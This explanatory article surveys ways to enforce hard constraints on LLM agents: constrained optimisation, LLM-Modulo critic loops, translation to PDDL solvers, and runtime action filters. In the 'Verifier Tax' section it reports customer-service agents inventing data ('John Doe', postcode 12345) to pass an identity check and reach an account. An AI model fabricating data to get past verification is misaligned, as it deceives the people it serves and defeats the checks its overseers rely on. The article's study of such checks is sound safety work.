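Training can strengthen a habit that a later instruction does not override. Dilkes and colleagues tested the Snake models on a version of the game in which apples subtracted a point instead of adding one. They explained the change in the prompt. The best Snake model did considerably worse than it had before training, but the average across all eight runs fell only slightly, well within the variation between runs.

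Researchers often separate the rule from the reward by using a constrained decision process. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, give the usual definition:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ξ

where cₜ is the cost at step t, ξ is the permitted total, and γ is the discount factor. No reward can buy extra cost beyond ξ, which solves the problem of choosing λ. But the limit still applies to an average. Suppose a deletion costs 1, no run has more than one, and γ is 1. A limit of 0.01 then allows a deletion in one run in a hundred. An agent that used the whole allowance would have a 99.3% chance of deleting at least one file in 500 runs.

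Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a deletion at step 200 counts as only 0.13, so the same limit would allow a deletion at that step in about 7.5% of runs.

Setting ξ to zero would express a hard constraint, but a softmax never gives a forbidden token a probability of exactly zero. Testing can't confirm that the violation rate is zero either. After n runs without a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs under the same conditions as real use.

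Chen, As and Krause try to learn the limits from examples of safe and unsafe text. Their method draws boundaries in the space of a model's hidden states and moves back any hidden state that crosses one. In three models, the boundaries classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly. The method can reduce harmful output, but a boundary that misclassifies one text in ten can't enforce a hard constraint.

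### Proposing plans and testing them

Outside checking takes the final decision away from the model. The best-known design is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed for planning (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024). It uses a description of the problem, a language model, and a set of critics, programs that each test one aspect of a plan.

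1. The model writes a complete plan.
2. The critics test it. For a trip, one might add up the costs and another check the arrival time.
3. If every critic accepts the plan, the program outputs it.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the critics' objections to the prompt, and the model tries again until it reaches a set number of attempts.

If the critics never accept a plan that breaks their rules, the system never outputs one, however poor the model is. This property is soundness. The system may still fail to find a plan that exists, so it is not complete. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finding a valid plan within K attempts is

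1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Kambhampati and colleagues report that about 12% of GPT-4's plans reached the goal without errors. At that rate, 15 attempts would produce at least one valid plan 85% of the time. On block-stacking puzzles with misleading names, GPT-4 solved one of 600 when the prompt contained no example. At that rate, 50 attempts would succeed only 8% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, because useful feedback raises the chance of success and repeating a mistake lowers it.

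According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), the loop reached 82% on ordinary block-stacking puzzles and 70% on delivery puzzles, but only about 10% on block-stacking puzzles with misleading names.

A loop with a verifier can also make a cheap model competitive. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) compared two ways of solving meeting-scheduling problems. The reasoning model o1-mini, working alone, got 94% right for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper non-reasoning model, got 97% right for $2.48 when a verifier gave it up to 50 attempts.

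This only works if the critics are reliable. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers gave worse results than taking its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found. The result concerns a 2023 model, but the danger remains whenever the critic is a language model. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which put the design into practice, guarantees only that the critics judged every plan the system outputs to be correct.

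*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to whole programs. A language model writes both a program to solve every problem of a given kind and a proof about that program, and a trusted verifier checks the proof. This can supply the completeness that a loop lacks, because a proof can cover problems that nobody has posed yet, though only those that fit the formal description.

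### Translating the problem for a solver

A language model can also hand the search to a conventional program. It reads the request and writes it in a formal language, a solver looks for a plan, and the model puts the result back into ordinary words. For planning, the usual language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. For the Lisbon trip, the constraints might include

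cost(flight out) + cost(hotel) + cost(flight home) ≤ 900

arrival ≤ Friday, 24:00

The solver plans the whole trip at once, so it won't choose the 300-euro hotel that leaves too little for the flight home. Any plan it returns satisfies the formal constraints. If no plan exists, a complete solver can prove it given enough time, whereas a propose-and-test loop runs out of attempts.

The gains can be large when the translation is easy, as in the swapping puzzles, where access to an exact solver greatly improved every model's accuracy. But translation is often the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. On one benchmark it cites, GPT-4o wrote PDDL with correct syntax 96.1% of the time, but the PDDL described the intended problem only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached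 34.2%.

If a model translates "arrive by Friday" as a limit on the departure time, the solver may return a trip that leaves on Friday evening and arrives on Saturday. The solver will correctly report that this trip meets every constraint it received, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

Models newer than GPT-4o write formal languages much better. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into code for NuSMV, a program that checks whether a system can ever violate a given property. The code was nearly perfect, and the resulting judgements of plan validity were highly accurate. These results don't show whether the translations captured the intended meaning, because a wrong translation can still give the right yes-or-no answer.

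### Filtering actions before they run

A solver needs a full description of the problem in advance, and an agent often doesn't have one. An action filter instead checks each action the agent proposes during the run, using a record of what has happened so far and a list of rules. It allows the action, blocks it, or replaces it. If every action passes through the filter and every check is correct, no action that breaks a listed rule runs.

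Dantas and colleagues report strong results for some filters. AgentSpec, which lets developers write rules in a small special-purpose language, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents. Each rule took milliseconds to check. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. It raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tasks GPT-5 completed also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C finds a permitted alternative when it rejects an action.

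Simply blocking an action can achieve much less. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Agents had to verify a customer's identity, get confirmation before changing an order, and use only real customer and order data. In the version with a checker, a second copy of the same model compared each action with these rules and explained any rejection. In the table, "safely" means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

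| Model and task | Finished, no checker | Finished safely, no checker | Finished, with checker | Finished safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that checkers intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe completion hardly improved. The agents rarely found a permitted way forward after a rejection. Checking and planning together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

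Most violations involved made-up data. In one case a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A separate audit found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, so the checker must have missed many of these cases.

The experiment is a poor test of filters in general. The agents almost never finished safely without a checker either, so the checker didn't cause the low scores. The checker was a small language model rather than a fixed program, and it let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 conversations.

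Sah and colleagues propose a stricter filter that records every name and number the customer or the database has supplied and rejects all others. It would have blocked "John Doe" without judging whether the name looked plausible, but they have not tested it. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain for seven of their nine main conclusions, many of which rest on a single study.

### What the guarantee depends on

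A critic, solver or filter can guarantee an outcome only if the formal rules match what the user wants and the program's record of the world is accurate. If each condition holds for 95% of tasks, independently of the other, even a flawless checker can guarantee the outcome for only about 90% of tasks.

A checker can't enforce requirements it isn't given. GPT-5.6 failed on the travel benchmark TREK mostly because it missed needs that travellers hadn't stated, and a checker built from the request would have missed them too. A plan can also meet every encoded constraint and still fail because the system has its facts wrong, as happened when the robot arm misjudged a scene.

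A checker can also reject every available action. Once the assistant has booked the 300-euro hotel, for example, a budget filter will correctly block every flight home, leaving the traveller stuck in Lisbon. Avoiding this requires checking, before booking the hotel, that enough money will remain for a flight. Dantas and colleagues found that the verified systems they reviewed handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than agents carry out in long software tasks.

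### Whether reasoning models still need a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so they concluded that it must be retrieving something similar rather than reasoning. Their strongest evidence was that performance collapsed when they disguised the names in a puzzle.

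That evidence no longer describes the best models. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that better prompting alone could beat earlier results obtained with outside verifiers. In Corrêa's tests, where the models had no tools, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer of the 360 problems when they were disguised with meaningless names. In four of the eight domains, it never identified the disguised puzzle in its reasoning, yet it solved only seven fewer problems across those four. It also wrote much longer reasoning for disguised problems, so the argument from constant time per token does not apply to reasoning models.

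A high success rate doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the strongest planning programs at planning how to make sandwiches for children with allergies (44 of 45 problems, against 31), but much worse at planning for planetary rovers (16, against 34). Corrêa counted only the plans that a validation program accepted. When a conventional planner fails, it normally returns nothing, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. The validator therefore adds a check that the model doesn't provide, even when the model finds more plans than any planner.

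The planners also needed far fewer computing resources, running on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finishing in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. A planner is usually the more efficient choice for a problem already written in a formal language. A language model has a clearer advantage when the request is vague or nobody has formalised the domain.

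Models that now plan without a checker may have relied on one during training. Outcome training needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and Huang and colleagues decided which plans earned the full reward with the same validation program that Corrêa used. GPT-5 solved 205 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, a difference Corrêa attributes to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.
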